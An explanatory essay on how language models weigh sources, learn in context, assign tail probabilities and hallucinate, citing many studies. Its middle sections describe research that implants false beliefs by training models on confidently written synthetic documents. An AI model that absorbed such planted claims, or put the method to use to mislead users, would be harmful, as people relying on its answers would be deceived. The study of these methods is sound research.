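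The proof needs strong assumptions. The model must fit the corpus distribution exactly, and the corpus must contain the prompt's concept. Each document must come from a hidden Markov model, a random process that moves between unseen states and emits a token from each. The separators between examples must not strongly favour one concept. The theorem also covers only which answer ranks first, so it does not guarantee the right probability for a low-ranked continuation like "floated".

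Xie and colleagues tested the idea on an artificial corpus of 1,000 documents and about 10 million tokens, generated from five concepts in equal proportions. They trained small transformers (the type of network behind GPT-3) and LSTMs (an older type) on it. Both became more accurate when prompts had more or longer examples. With 64 examples of ten tokens each and the smallest vocabulary, a 16-layer transformer reached 85% accuracy. The ability to learn from examples disappeared when the corpus had only one concept or when its tokens followed each other at random. It also failed on prompts from concepts missing from the corpus. This is consistent with the formula, because those concepts have no weight for the context to increase.

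Other results fit the theory less well. A 12-layer and a 16-layer transformer had the same loss on new documents, 1.33, but the larger one was slightly more accurate on prompts at each of the two smaller vocabulary sizes. An LSTM was more accurate than both, at 96%, despite its higher loss of 1.35. Putting the same four examples in a different order changed a transformer's accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points. The loss is an average over ordinary documents, so it is a poor measure of how a network behaves on kinds of text that are rare in the corpus, which include many of the prompts that people type into a model.

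### Truthful and untruthful writers

Medical misinformation is harder to tell from factual writing than a fairy tale is, because it can look a lot like real medical advice. Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023), in *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, propose that models can still partly separate the two, because truthful writers have features in common. In their terms, each writer or publisher is an agent, and a persona is a group of agents with shared features, such as a formal style and agreement on certain facts. If a model infers from the context that an agent belongs to a truthful persona, it can favour true continuations even on topics where it has read nothing by that agent. The hypothesis covers falsehoods that people wrote, such as conspiracy theories, but not those that a model makes up.

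Joshi and colleagues first tested whether they could predict from a question alone if a model's answer would be true. They gave Alpaca, a model trained to follow instructions, the questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. They then trained a linear classifier, or probe, to predict the truth of each answer from the network's activations before the answer began. The probe's F1, a score that combines missed cases and false alarms, was about 65%. A probe that used activations from the instruction before each question did no better than guessing. The question probe beat chance in five of the six largest categories of question, so it was not simply detecting topics that Alpaca knew well. Its score is still modest, which suggests that the wording of a question is weak evidence about the kind of text it belongs to.

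They also trained Alpaca further on true answers to some of the questions and tested it on 164 others that shared no facts with them. An automatic judge rated 39% of its answers true before this training and 74% after it. Training on false answers lowered the figure to 10%. The same amount of training on ordinary trivia did not help, so the gain did not come from practice at answering questions. On a separate set of 83 misconceptions, however, the share of true answers rose only from 54% to 59%, well within the margin of error. Joshi and colleagues also point out that many TruthfulQA questions presuppose something false and that "no" is often the right answer, so part of the larger gain may come from learning to contradict the question.

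To control the corpus completely, they trained small transformers on arithmetic. Each line of training text named an agent and gave an equation with an invented operator. Every operator had a true and a false meaning, so "3 op 2" might equal 5 under the true one and 1 under the false one, and each agent used the true meaning at its own rate. In one experiment, three agents used all four operators, while four newcomers used only three of them. If two of the first three agents were mostly truthful with every operator and the third with none, the network extended the pattern to the missing operator, giving true answers for the newcomer with a truthful record and false ones for the newcomer with an untruthful record.

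The pattern did not hold when each established agent was truthful about only two of the operators, with little overlap between agents. The network then gave false answers even for the most truthful newcomer, because the established agent most like it used the false meaning of the missing operator. The training text still contained true answers for every operator, but nothing connected them. By the same reasoning, a model can carry caution from one topic to another only if careful writing on different topics has something in common, as it often does on the internet.

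### Simulators

*Simulators*, an essay by the AI researcher Janus, gives an informal version of the mixture idea. It describes the training objective as "Bayes-optimal conditional inference over the prior of the training distribution". This means that the corpus sets the starting weight of each source and the prompt updates it. Janus calls the network a simulator and the things that appear in its text simulacra. Janus compares the simulator to the laws of physics, which govern people and rocks without having anyone's goals.

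A better predictor does not necessarily write about wiser people or more realistic events. A network that predicts stories well must also predict their characters' mistakes. Janus mentions one predictable pattern, the ambitious villain brought down by an oversight. Inside a story, the most likely outcome is the one that usually follows in similar stories, even where real life would go differently.

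The main objection is that a trained network need not calculate a weighted sum over sources. Janus makes the claim only for a network whose objective really is prediction, and training may not fully produce one. Even perfect prediction guarantees only that the network's outputs equal the weighted sum. The network need not contain a list of sources, with a weight and a separate prediction for each. A table of counts, for example, satisfies the formula without recording where any text came from. The formula also holds for every way of sorting the corpus into sources, so it doesn't show which one the network uses.

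The account can also explain too much, because whether a model's statement is true or false, one can always say that the model was simulating someone who believed it. The persona hypothesis is more useful here because it makes predictions that could fail, such as the one about the newcomers in the arithmetic experiment.

Joshi and colleagues also probed the arithmetic network's activations just before it gave a result. Whichever agent the line named, the probes recovered the true answer at least 92% of the time and the false one at least 79% of the time, compared with about 46% and 25% for answers to an unrelated operation. The network apparently computed both answers and then gave the one that matched the agent. This resembles a mixture, but the network had four layers and read the agent's name at the start of every line. Large models have to infer the source from ordinary prose, and they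 may handle it quite differently.

### Real, famous and invented names

Models can separate fact from fiction very well when asked directly. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, gave Qwen3-8B, a small open model, prompts of the form "Is Hogwarts real or fictional? It is" and compared the probabilities of "real" and "fictional" as the next word. They used 24 famous fictions, such as Wakanda and Sherlock Holmes, and 24 invented names, such as the mineral orrenite and the city of Brennmark. They paired each with something real of the same type, such as Brennmark with Trondheim.

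On average, the model gave "real" a probability of 0.2% for the famous fictions and 0.8% for the invented names. The real names paired with the famous fictions, which include Toyota and Princess Diana, got 99.4%. Those paired with the invented names got 94.6%, perhaps because they include obscure ones such as the English town of Ravenglass. The model therefore seems somewhat less likely to judge a name real if it is unfamiliar, which is sensible in general but makes it underestimate the probability that some small towns are real. The test is also easy because the question itself raises the possibility of fiction, unlike a prompt that begins "The mayor of Brennmark announced".

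Invented names cause more trouble when they appear in the surrounding text. In *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) asked 21 models whether statements such as "The city of Surat is located in India" were true, false or neither, then asked again after a list of 100 statements about things that do not exist. Some lists came from well-known fiction and included the claim that Bikini Bottom, the home of the cartoon character SpongeBob, is in the Pacific Ocean. Others used made-up names, as in "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates". The table gives the median share of true statements that a model accepted without the list but not after it.

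| Statements in the list | Cities | Word definitions |
|---|---|---|
| Made-up names, spelled like real ones | 51% | 49% |
| Made-up names, spelled like fictional ones | 53% | 67% |
| Well-known fiction | 27% | 34% |
| Well-known fiction, only claims true in the story | 17% | 29% |

A third topic, medicine, showed the pattern less strongly. The mixture formula may explain why both kinds of list do damage. After a hundred statements about places that do not exist, the next statement probably belongs to the same series, so "true" becomes a less likely answer regardless of the statement's content. The formula may also explain why fiction does less damage. Bikini Bottom occurs almost entirely in texts about one cartoon, so a model can assign it to that source and keep it separate from real geography. Norminsk occurs in no source, so the model has to extrapolate from spelling and sentence form,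 which resemble those of real geography.

Dies and colleagues conclude, more cautiously, that familiarity is associated with stability. They cannot see the models' training data, and they accept that other differences between the lists may contribute.

A probe on the models' activations was also retrained with statements about nonexistent things labelled as true. On every topic, the retrained probe rejected fewer than 8% of the true statements it had previously accepted. The models' internal representations of true statements therefore remained easy to distinguish from those of other statements, even when the models' answers were easy to change.

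### Fiction that looks like fact

The mixture formula can lower the weight of fiction only if fiction reads differently from factual text. In *FictionalQA*, Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025) deliberately removed this difference. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o invent ordinary-sounding events, with made-up people and places but no magic or space travel, and write each one up as news articles, social media feeds, encyclopedia entries, corporate documents and blog posts. They then trained several base models further on text that was 5% these documents and 95% ordinary web text.

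The models became better at answering questions about the invented events, including questions that GPT-4o could not answer without the documents. The names occur only in the invented reports, so a question that mentions them gives those reports nearly all the weight in the formula. The reports are written in the style of journalism or reference works.

The models learned more from diverse documents than from plain structured lists of the same facts. Models may therefore learn an invented event better when many people retell it in different forms, like a rumour or an urban legend, than when it appears in a single list. Kirchenbauer and colleagues caution that some of their results may come from the models learning the general character of the invented text rather than its individual facts.

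Recognising a dubious document does not seem to protect a model from learning its claims. *Believe It or Not* (2025) trained Llama 3.3 70B, a large open model, on documents that another model had written in support of false claims. When asked how machine-made such documents looked, the original Llama rated those on most subjects as highly synthetic. It still came to treat the claims as true after training on them. This is probably because each training step changes parameters that the network also uses for other texts. A claim learned from one kind of document would therefore affect the model's predictions on other kinds unless other training text counteracted it.

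Sutradhar and Roger measured how far the effects of such training spread. They trained 25 copies of Qwen3-8B, each on 10,000 documents that confidently asserted one false claim, like "Apple Inc. was founded in 1995 by Bill Gates". They also trained a different version on documents about 1,025 claims, each labeled at the top with its claim. Then they repeated the test of real and fictional names. In the table, separation is the average probability of "real" for real names minus the average for fictional or invented names, so a perfect score is 1.

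| Names | Training | "Real" for real names | "Real" for the others | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Famous fiction | None | 0.994 | 0.002 | 0.992 |
| Famous fiction | One false claim, no labels | 0.988 | 0.063 | 0.925 |
| Famous fiction | Many claims, labelled | 0.994 | 0.009 | 0.985 |
| Invented | None | 0.946 | 0.008 | 0.938 |
| Invented | One false claim, no labels | 0.963 | 0.343 | 0.620 |
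| Invented | Many claims, labelled | 0.958 | 0.116 | 0.842 |

The copies trained on documents about one false claim became more likely to treat invented things as real, giving things like orrenite an average probability of about a third, but did not become more likely to treat real things as invented. Famous fictions were much less affected, presumably because so many texts in the corpus treat Hogwarts as a story. The corpus contains no statement that orrenite does not exist, so a model can estimate whether it is real only from how often unfamiliar things in factual-looking text turn out to be real. Training on thousands of false documents written in a confident tone may well have changed that estimate.

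### Source labels

If every document opened with a reliable label such as "news" or "novel", a model could give the right source a weight of 1 before the first sentence. During training, it could then learn how often glasses float in novels without changing its predictions for news. In Joshi and colleagues' arithmetic experiment, the agents' names served as such labels and let the network learn contradictory answers to the same equation.

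Sutradhar and Roger's labels did something similar for prose. The model learned to treat a label's claim as true in the text that followed, even if the claim had not appeared in training. On simple questions about such claims, the original model answered in line with the label, without citing it as the basis, only 9% of the time. After training on 10,000 claims, it did so 86% of the time. Given a label that dated Apple's founding to 1995, one version of the model worked out that the company would be 28 years old in 2023. The version trained with labels also kept more of its ability to reject invented names than the copies trained without them.

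The labels probably don't fully explain that result. The labelled version also trained on documents with true claims and on ordinary instructions without a label, and it had about 500 documents per claim instead of 10,000. When Sutradhar and Roger trained only on labelled documents, the model asserted the false claims 56% of the time with no label present. Every document in that training had a label, so the model had no examples of how to respond without one. Adding ordinary questions with the original model's answers reduced the problem.

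These experiments are tiny compared with the pretraining of a large model, where nobody could label trillions of tokens by hand. A page's web address could serve as a rough label, because it often distinguishes a newspaper from a site for amateur fiction. But the address would not separate a newspaper's errors from its accurate reports, or an encyclopedia's plot summaries from its history. Most people type their prompts without any label, so the model has to infer the source from the words alone. A short question in plain language may fit a reference work, a forum argument and the first line of a story almost equally well.

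## Why unlikely continuations keep some probability

In the glass example, "floated" keeps a probability of 0.07% even after a sentence about an insurance claim. A real model would also give a little probability to "sang" or "Thursday", which may never follow those words in its corpus. Four things keep such probabilities above zero: rare text that does occur, the logarithm in the loss, the softmax function, and parameters shared across many contexts.

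### Rare text and the logarithm

The simplest reason an unlikely continuation keeps some probability is that it sometimes occurs. "Floated" follows ten of the 1,000 falling glasses in the invented corpus, so 1% is the correct probability for it. Such continuations are individually rare but together make up a lot of text. In *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling*, LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell (2022) point out that people constantly produce sentences nobody has produced before. Language therefore has a heavy tail, meaning that very improbable sentences add up to a large share of the total probability.

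The logarithmic loss heavily penalizes a model for giving almost no probability to a rare continuation that occurs. The loss for a token that occurs rises from 4.6 nats at a probability of 1% to 27.6 nats at one in a trillion. At a probability of zero the loss would be infinite, and one such token would make the average over trillions of tokens infinite too. The model must therefore give some probability to every continuation in the corpus.

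This does not explain why text missing from the corpus keeps some probability. If "sang" never follows the glass, the loss contains no term for it there, and the best probability for it is exactly zero. Any probability it receives raises the loss indirectly, because that probability has to come from the other tokens. If "sang" had 1% and the probabilities of the other three tokens shrank to make room, the loss would rise by about 0.01 nats per case, or 10 nats over the 1,000 cases. Aboulalaâ writes that the loss puts no penalty on unseen text, which is true of the individual terms but not of the total. Since the loss pushes the probability of unseen continuations toward zero, something else must be keeping it above zero.

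The downward pressure on "sang" weakens as its probability shrinks. Each training step lowers its logit in proportion to its current probability, so the total push from 1,000 cases is 10 when the probability is 1% and only 0.001 when it is one in a million. With a fixed step size and no other influences on the logit, going from 1% to one in a million takes about 10,000 times as many steps as going from 1% to 0.5%.

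### Softmax and the size of the vocabulary

Softmax gives every token a probability above zero, because the exponential of a finite number is always positive. A token would need a logit of minus infinity to get a probability of zero, but each logit is the inner product of two vectors with finite entries, so it is always finite.

Each unlikely token's probability can be arbitrarily small, but a vocabulary contains many tokens. Suppose one token has the highest logit and 100,000 others each have a logit 15 lower. Each of these is exp(−15), or about 0.000000306, times as probable as the top token. Together they are about 0.031 times as probable, so they make up 0.031/1.031, or about 3%, of the total probability. This share is very sensitive to the gap between the logits.

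| Gap below the top logit | Probability of each other token | All 100,000 together | Top token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 in 485 million | 0.02% | 99.98% |
| 15 | 1 in 3.4 million | 3% | 97% |
| 12 | 1 in 263,000 | 38% | 62% |
| 10 | 1 in 122,000 | 82% | 18% |

At a gap of 10, the top token has a probability of 18% and each of the others is negligible by comparison, yet together the others would supply four out of five tokens if the model sampled from these probabilities. In a real model the gaps vary from token to token. Aboulalaâ puts the tail at a few per cent in practice and also uses an illustrative figure of 3%, or one token in every 33. A larger vocabulary increases the tail's total probability, and 200,000 tokens at a gap of 15 would hold almost 6%.

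### Shared parameters

Softmax guarantees unseen continuations a probability above zero, but how far above depends largely on the parameters that different contexts share. If every context had its own parameters, as in a table, training could push the logits of unseen continuations down indefinitely. In a network, a training step that makes "floated" more probable in one context usually makes it more probable in similar contexts too, even those where it never occurs. Aboulalaâ argues that a network cannot give probability to every text in its corpus without also giving some to texts that lie between them.

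Much of this spreading is desirable, because without it a model could never write a new sentence. LeBrun and colleagues give the example of a sentence about a park pond full to the brim with Diet Coke. Nobody is likely to have written it before, but it is far more probable as English than an equally new string of broken word fragments, so a good model should give it much more probability. Sharing parameters makes this possible, but it does not guarantee that the probability goes to sensible sentences.

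### An artificial language with known probabilities

Nobody knows the true probability of an English sentence, so it is hard to check whether a model assigns it too much or too little. LeBrun and colleagues therefore built a language whose probabilities they could calculate. They trained a medium-sized GPT-2 from scratch on 1.5 million sentences from the web and treated its output as the language. They then trained new models on a million sentences sampled from it and compared the new models' probabilities with the true ones on another 500,000 sentences. They calculated the error for each sentence as the logarithm of the model's probability minus the logarithm of the true probability, so a negative error meant that the model had underestimated the sentence's probability.

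Both LSTMs and transformers underestimated the probability of most test sentences, with larger errors for rarer sentences. After about five passes through the data, a medium-sized GPT-2 had an average error close to zero on its training sentences, but it still gave new sentences from the same language too little probability. When LeBrun and colleagues trained further models on 30 million sentences, in 60 fresh batches, the error fell at first and then levelled off.

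Any imperfect model will underestimate on average, because this error, averaged over sentences drawn from the language, equals minus the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the language to the model. Rarer sentences also tend to be longer, so small errors add up over more tokens, which may explain part of the trend. Where the missing probability went is more informative than the underestimation itself.

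The model moved probability from rare but well-formed sentences to nonsense, not to the most common sentences. To test this, LeBrun and colleagues made 30 successive random edits to each test sentence, each time swapping, deleting, inserting or replacing a token. They scored the 15 million results with the model trained on 30 million sentences. The model gave rare sentences too little probability in their original form. After some edits its probabilities were about right, and after more edits they were too high.

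These models are tiny and old by current standards, and the "language" was generated by a network. LeBrun and colleagues acknowledge that it probably has less structure than real language. They expected it to be easier to model than English, because the models were the same type as the one that generated the text. The experiment is good evidence that this kind of error exists, but the error could be much larger or smaller in a current model.

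### Comparison with a real corpus

In a newer study, *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions*, Izzo (2026) used real text. The study covered the Pythia models, which have between 70 million and 12 billion parameters and were trained on the Pile, a public corpus. Izzo looked up how often each token follows each of about 84,000 contexts in the Pile and compared these frequencies with the models' probabilities. Almost all the contexts in a random sample would have occurred only once, so Izzo drew equal numbers, where possible, from groups of contexts with different lengths and frequencies.

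The measure was total variation distance, the share of probability that would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. For a fifth of the contexts it was at most 0.0056, an almost perfect match. For the rest it ranged up to complete disagreement. Larger models and longer training generally improved the match. The match was especially poor for frequent contexts with many different continuations, which is surprising because frequent contexts provide the most evidence.

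LeBrun and colleagues found that their models were more accurate on artificial languages that spread probability more evenly, which seems to contradict Izzo's result. Both results could be right, because LeBrun and colleagues changed the evenness of a whole language and measured errors on complete sentences, while Izzo compared single contexts within one corpus.

The starting parameters and the order of the data are random in training. Izzo checked how much this randomness matters by comparing models that other researchers had trained several times on the same corpus. For the two larger sizes in this test, the copies differed less from each other than they did on average from the corpus, so most of the gap between the models and the corpus at those sizes is systematic.

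Frequencies based on a few occurrences can be poor forecasts, so this kind of gap is not always a mistake. Izzo lists this sampling noise among the possible sources of the gap. The comparison also covers only contexts that occur in the corpus, so it can't measure how much probability models give to nonsense that no one has written.

### The softmax bottleneck

The network's last step may introduce error, because it computes the logits from context and token vectors that have far fewer dimensions than the vocabulary has tokens. *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2017) shows what this prevents the network from representing.

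We can put the true log probabilities in a table with a row for each context and a column for each token. The table's rank is the smallest number of rows whose weighted sums can produce all the others. If the vectors have d dimensions, the model's table of log probabilities has a rank of at most d + 1. The inner products contribute up to d, and softmax adds at most one more because it subtracts a single number from all the logits in a row. If the true table has a higher rank, the model must be wrong about at least one context, however large the rest of the network is.

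*Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Finlayson, Koller and colleagues, 2023) uses a toy model with three tokens and one dimension. The tokens could be "shattered", "bounced" and "floated", with vectors of 0.71, 0.55 and 0.29. The context supplies a single number h, and the logits are 0.71h, 0.55h and 0.29h. If h is positive, "shattered" is the most likely token, and if h is negative, "floated" is. "Bounced" is always in the middle, and no value of h gives it a probability above 34%.

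Now suppose that "The rubber ball fell and" is always followed by "bounced". The loss is lowest when h is about 1.16, which gives "shattered" 41%, "bounced" 34% and "floated" 25%. Two thirds of the probability goes to continuations that never occur after this context, and more training cannot improve on that.

Real models have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, which removes the worst of the problem. Godey and Artzi (2026) prove in *Lost in Backpropagation* that two dimensions are enough to give the most probable token its correct probability to any precision, whatever the size of the vocabulary. The token vectors can be arranged around a circle, so that each one is the furthest out in some direction. The limited number of dimensions still restricts how the model divides the remaining probability, including the tail.

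It is harder to say whether real language exceeds the limit. Yang and colleagues hypothesised that the table for real language has a very high rank, because small changes in context can change which words are likely, but they accepted that a proof might be impossible. As evidence, they replaced the single softmax with a weighted average of several, which is not subject to the limit. On a standard test of newspaper text, this lowered the loss by about 0.05 nats per word with slightly fewer parameters, though the change may also have helped for other reasons.

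#### From the bottleneck to the tail

Finlayson and colleagues connect these errors to the tail through a simple bound. Suppose that the model's probability q never falls below a fraction f of the true probability p for any token. The tokens other than i then have a combined probability of at least f × (1 − p(i)), and what is left for token i is

q(i) ≤ 1 − f × (1 − p(i)) ≤ p(i) + (1 − f).

If every token gets at least 99% of its true probability, f is 0.99 and no token's probability can be more than one percentage point too high. An extra point hardly matters for "shattered" at 90%, but a token that never occurs could have any probability up to 1%. Any token above 1% must therefore be a real possibility, but a token below 1% may not be. Finlayson and colleagues use this to explain why excluding low-probability tokens improves generated text. The bottleneck makes some error unavoidable when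 the true rank is too high, but the value of f for a real model is an assumption.

They also propose a test that uses the token vectors rather than a threshold alone. In the toy model, h = 2.55 gives "shattered" 50%, "bounced" 33% and "floated" 17%. The model would give the same output for a language in which "shattered" has about 70%, "floated" has about 30% and "bounced" never occurs, because that output is the closest it can get. So "bounced" may be impossible despite its 33%, but "floated" must be possible, provided that no true probability is more than 1.9 times the model's. A threshold couldn't keep "floated" and reject "bounced", because the model gives "bounced" the higher probability.

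In a pilot study with GPT-2, the test gave modest gains. When Finlayson and colleagues used strict settings, which reject many tokens, the largest version's score for similarity to human text rose from 87.1 to 89.6. The score also rose as they included more of the constraints that the token vectors impose, which is their most direct evidence that the bottleneck causes errors. With settings tuned for ordinary use, no method was consistently best, and people who compared the texts only slightly preferred those from the new method.

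Izzo's results are evidence against the bottleneck being the main explanation. Izzo fitted the corpus's next-token frequencies for the 84,000 contexts using logits of rank 2,560, the limit for the Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters, but without the network's other restrictions. This fit was far better than even the largest trained model's, so the output layer could have represented these distributions much more accurately than the models did. The main caveat is that the models made about 300 billion predictions in training, and a rank of 2,560 may be too low for all of them at once.

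#### Effects on training

The output layer may do more harm by weakening the training signal. For each context, the loss produces a correction for every token in the vocabulary, but the output layer compresses these corrections into only as many numbers as the context vector has dimensions before passing them back to the rest of the network. Godey and Artzi measured the effect in five model families, including Llama 3 and Qwen 3, and found that 95 to 99% of the corrections' combined size disappeared. The remaining signal was only weakly aligned with the original. The correction for the token that occurred kept its sign, but those for the other tokens became mostly noise.

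They also trained eight models with about two billion parameters each, identical except for the rank of the output layer. The rank-4,096 model reached the rank-32 model's final loss after a sixteenth of the training. In another experiment, each text consisted of a single repeated token. A network could in principle represent this language almost perfectly, but with a vocabulary of 131,072 tokens, the network failed to learn it at any learning rate they tried.

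Models still learn a great deal despite this, so losing 95% of the signal does not reduce learning by the same proportion. The noise could plausibly make tail probabilities less accurate than the rank limit alone would make them. The original concern also remains, and *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) describes the bottleneck as partly limiting what models can express in practice.

### Outputs too rare to sample

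A model's probability for a particular next token is easy to read off, however small it is, and multiplying such probabilities gives the probability of an exact text. It is harder to calculate the probability of a property that many texts share, such as being very hard to read, because there are far too many texts to add up. Sampling may not help either, since if only one output in a billion has the property, even a billion samples may not include one. Such outputs still matter for widely used models. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) cites a Google report that Gemini models process about 10¹⁵ tokens a month. At that scale, something that happens once per billion tokens could happen up to a million times a month.

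Importance sampling avoids the problem by sampling the rare event more often and then correcting for the bias. Suppose an event has a probability of one in a million, and biased sampling makes it 100,000 times more likely. A thousand biased samples would then contain about 100 cases. Counting each case as 1/100,000 gives a total of 0.001, and dividing by the thousand samples gives back one in a million. In practice, each sample is weighted by its probability under the original distribution divided by its probability under the biased one.

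Wu and Hilton (2024) tested how well such methods work on transformers with one, two and four layers in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. They fed the models random inputs of eight types, such as strings of Spanish words or fragments of computer code, and asked how often a model would rank a given token as the most likely. They measured the true frequencies by running each model on 2³² (about 4.3 billion) inputs. They then picked tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, and allowed each method only 2¹⁶ (65,536) runs, which is too few for ordinary sampling to find most of these tokens even once.

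Two versions of importance sampling did best. One sampled input tokens more often if they tended to raise the target token's logit, treating each position separately. The other changed an input one token at a time in a random walk towards inputs that favoured the target. The first, simpler version did better on the smaller models and the random walk did better on the larger ones, perhaps because combinations of tokens matter more in larger models.

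Importance sampling still has to find inputs that produce the rare output, which may be impossible for some models, so Wu and Hilton also tried methods that extrapolate from the network's internal activations. The better method splits each activation vector into two uncorrelated parts and recombines parts from different inputs as if they were independent, which turns 65,536 samples into about 4.3 billion artificial samples. It beat ordinary sampling but not importance sampling.

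The models in this experiment always output their most probable token, so all the randomness comes from the inputs. The experiment shows how often a rare token becomes the most probable one, but not how much probability it keeps when another token ranks first. The inputs were also gibberish, with every token drawn independently.

Dorman and colleagues studied the rare outputs of a language model. They had TinyStories-8M, an 8-million-parameter model trained on simple children's stories, continue an opening about a rhinoceros for 100 tokens. Among other things, they asked how often the continuation would be hard to read, according to an index based on word and sentence length. A score of 1 suits children of five or six, and 14 suits university students.

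The method starts from a completed story, cuts it at some point, lets the model rewrite the rest, and accepts or rejects the new version by a rule that favours extreme scores. The researchers ran this at ten strengths of bias in each direction and reweighted the results to recover the model's original distribution. With the same number of tokens, about 400 million, ordinary sampling produced 4.2 million stories, but few or none had extreme scores. The biased method reached probability densities orders of magnitude lower. Its estimates at the far ends were still changing as the runs got longer, so they are probably right only to the nearest power of ten.

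Many of the hardest texts were unsophisticated. In one, the rhinoceros has a friend called "Trurururu", and the text soon becomes the syllable "ru" repeated dozens of times. Nothing like it occurs in the training stories, yet the model gave such texts a high probability compared with other unusual ones, presumably because each further "ru" is a likely continuation of a text that already contains so many. Dorman and colleagues suggest that the model falls back on simple patterns such as repetition when a text is outside the range of its training text.

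The low probabilities in a model's distribution reflect both rare text and estimation error, and the size of a probability does not show which is responsible. "Floated" can have a probability of 1% because ten fairy tales in the corpus use it in that context, while another token with the same probability may never occur there.

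## Why a well-fitted model still produces false statements

A base model repeats some false statements from its training corpus and invents others. For example, a version of BERT trained only on Wikipedia described 1902 elections to the Lok Sabha, which appear nowhere in its corpus. Researchers call plausible false statements of both kinds hallucinations. Correcting every error in the corpus would eliminate the repeated falsehoods, but several theorems show that, for some types of fact, a model that fits a perfectly accurate corpus would still invent new ones.

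### Repeated and invented falsehoods

If 60 of 100 passages about a medical myth assert it and 40 deny it, a perfectly fitted model produces the false claim 60% of the time when the context gives no hint about the writer. Better training brings an imperfect model closer to that 60% rate, not to zero. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) describes this as "garbage in, garbage out" and too obvious to need formal treatment.

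Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans designed the TruthfulQA test in 2021 to measure how often models repeat human misconceptions. They called these false answers "imitative falsehoods". Joshi and colleagues trained Alpaca on true answers to some of the test's questions, which raised its score on others. Kalai and colleagues also cite evidence that post-training reduces common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. An assistant's score on such a test therefore depends on its post-training as well as its pretraining corpus.

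The falsehoods that models invent are often about obscure details. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for first author Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. For a revised version of the paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek what "PGGB" stands for and got three different wrong answers, one of which was an investment fund.

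Asking the same question several times can help tell the two types of false statement apart. A misconception that dominates the corpus will probably come back in much the same form each time, while an invented date is likely to change.

### How much the corpus leaves out

The theorems about invented falsehoods build on an estimate of how much a sample is missing, which Alan Turing devised and I. J. Good published in 1953. Suppose a corpus is a random sample of 10,000 documents from everything people might write, and each document states one fact. In 2,000 of the documents, the fact appears nowhere else in the sample. The missing mass is the chance that the next document states a fact the sample does not contain, and the Good-Turing estimate of it is 2,000/10,000, or 20%.

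If we remove one document at random from a sample of 10,000, there is a 20% chance that none of the other 9,999 states the same fact, because 2,000 of the documents state a fact found in no other. A new document would also be a random draw, so it should have about the same chance of stating a fact that isn't in the sample.

The 20% is a share of documents, not of distinct facts. The other 8,000 documents state facts that appear at least twice, so they contain at most 4,000 distinct facts. The 2,000 facts that appear once, called singletons, therefore make up at least a third of the distinct facts in the sample.

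The supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* gives a guarantee that holds for any distribution. With a probability of at least 1 − γ, the estimate for a sample of N documents is within

1/N + 2.42 × √(ln(4/γ)/N)

of the true missing mass. At 95% confidence, this is about five percentage points for 10,000 documents and half a point for a million.

More text does not necessarily eliminate the missing mass. Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, point out that in many collections the share of items that appear exactly once stays roughly constant as the collection grows. The notes of public meetings, for example, are full of details that nobody repeats elsewhere. Developers also delete duplicate text, which can leave a fact with only one mention.

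### The theorem of Kalai and Vempala

Kalai and Vempala give the example "Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich at Salumeria for lunch last Tuesday". A good predictor should assign some probability to sentences like this so that, for example, a phone can suggest "sandwich" after "tuna". But a sentence like this that a model generates from scratch is almost certainly false.

Their theorem defines calibration over pieces of information, which they call factoids, rather than over tokens. The probability that a new document states factoid y, in any wording, is p(y), and the probability that the model's output does is g(y). The model is calibrated if the average p among all factoids with the same g equals that g. For example, if the model gives each of a million factoids a probability of one in ten million, those factoids should together make up 10% of what people write. The model can meet this condition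 without distinguishing the factoids people will write about from the ones they won't.

Calibration on tokens is not enough for the theorem to apply. Trigram models, which predict each token from the previous two, are calibrated on tokens, but they write mostly gibberish and so rarely state anything definite enough to be false.

The theorem also assumes an idealised world. Documents are independent draws from a distribution that never changes, each one states at most one factoid, and all the factoids they state are true. The model writes without a prompt. False factoids greatly outnumber true ones, so that the number of true ones is at most e^(−s) times the number of false ones for some large s. Finally, every factoid missing from the training data is equally likely to be true and has the same expected frequency. With a probability of at least 1 − γ, the model's hallucination rate then satisfies

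rate ≥ MF − Mis − 3e^(−s)/γ − √(6 ln(6/γ)/n).

MF is the Good-Turing estimate, and n is the number of training documents. Mis is the model's miscalibration, measured as the total variation distance between g and a second distribution. That distribution is made by sorting the factoids into bins by their g and spreading each bin's total p evenly over its members. The third term mainly allows for lucky guesses, and the last one for error in the Good-Turing estimate.

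Suppose that 20% of a million documents each state a factoid found in no other document, miscalibration is 2%, and there are 100,000 false factoids for each true one. At 99% confidence, the lower bound on the share of the model's factoids that are false is 0.200 − 0.020 − 0.003 − 0.006, or about 17%.

In the proof, a calibrated model has to give unseen factoids about as much total probability as they really have, an amount called the missing mass. The model cannot distinguish the true ones from the false ones, and since nearly all are false, nearly all of that probability goes to falsehoods.

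#### Arbitrary and systematic facts

The assumption that all unseen factoids are equally likely to be true limits the theorem to arbitrary facts. Other people's lunches are almost no help in guessing what Alexa Wilkins ate, and other people's birthdays are no help in guessing hers. But a model that has learned the rule for comparing numbers can produce 572 < 120523 and reject the reverse, even if the statement never appears in the corpus. Models do make mistakes in arithmetic, but fitting the corpus doesn't force them to. Some facts fall in between, such as the lunches of someone who always eats the same thing.

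The theorem does not explain the well-known problem of invented book and article references. Authors want people to find their work, so most references appear in several places, such as an author's web page and a publication index. Few are singletons, so little of the probability is missing. Kalai and Vempala suggest that the cause may be the limited capacity of networks, which have to store a great deal besides titles.

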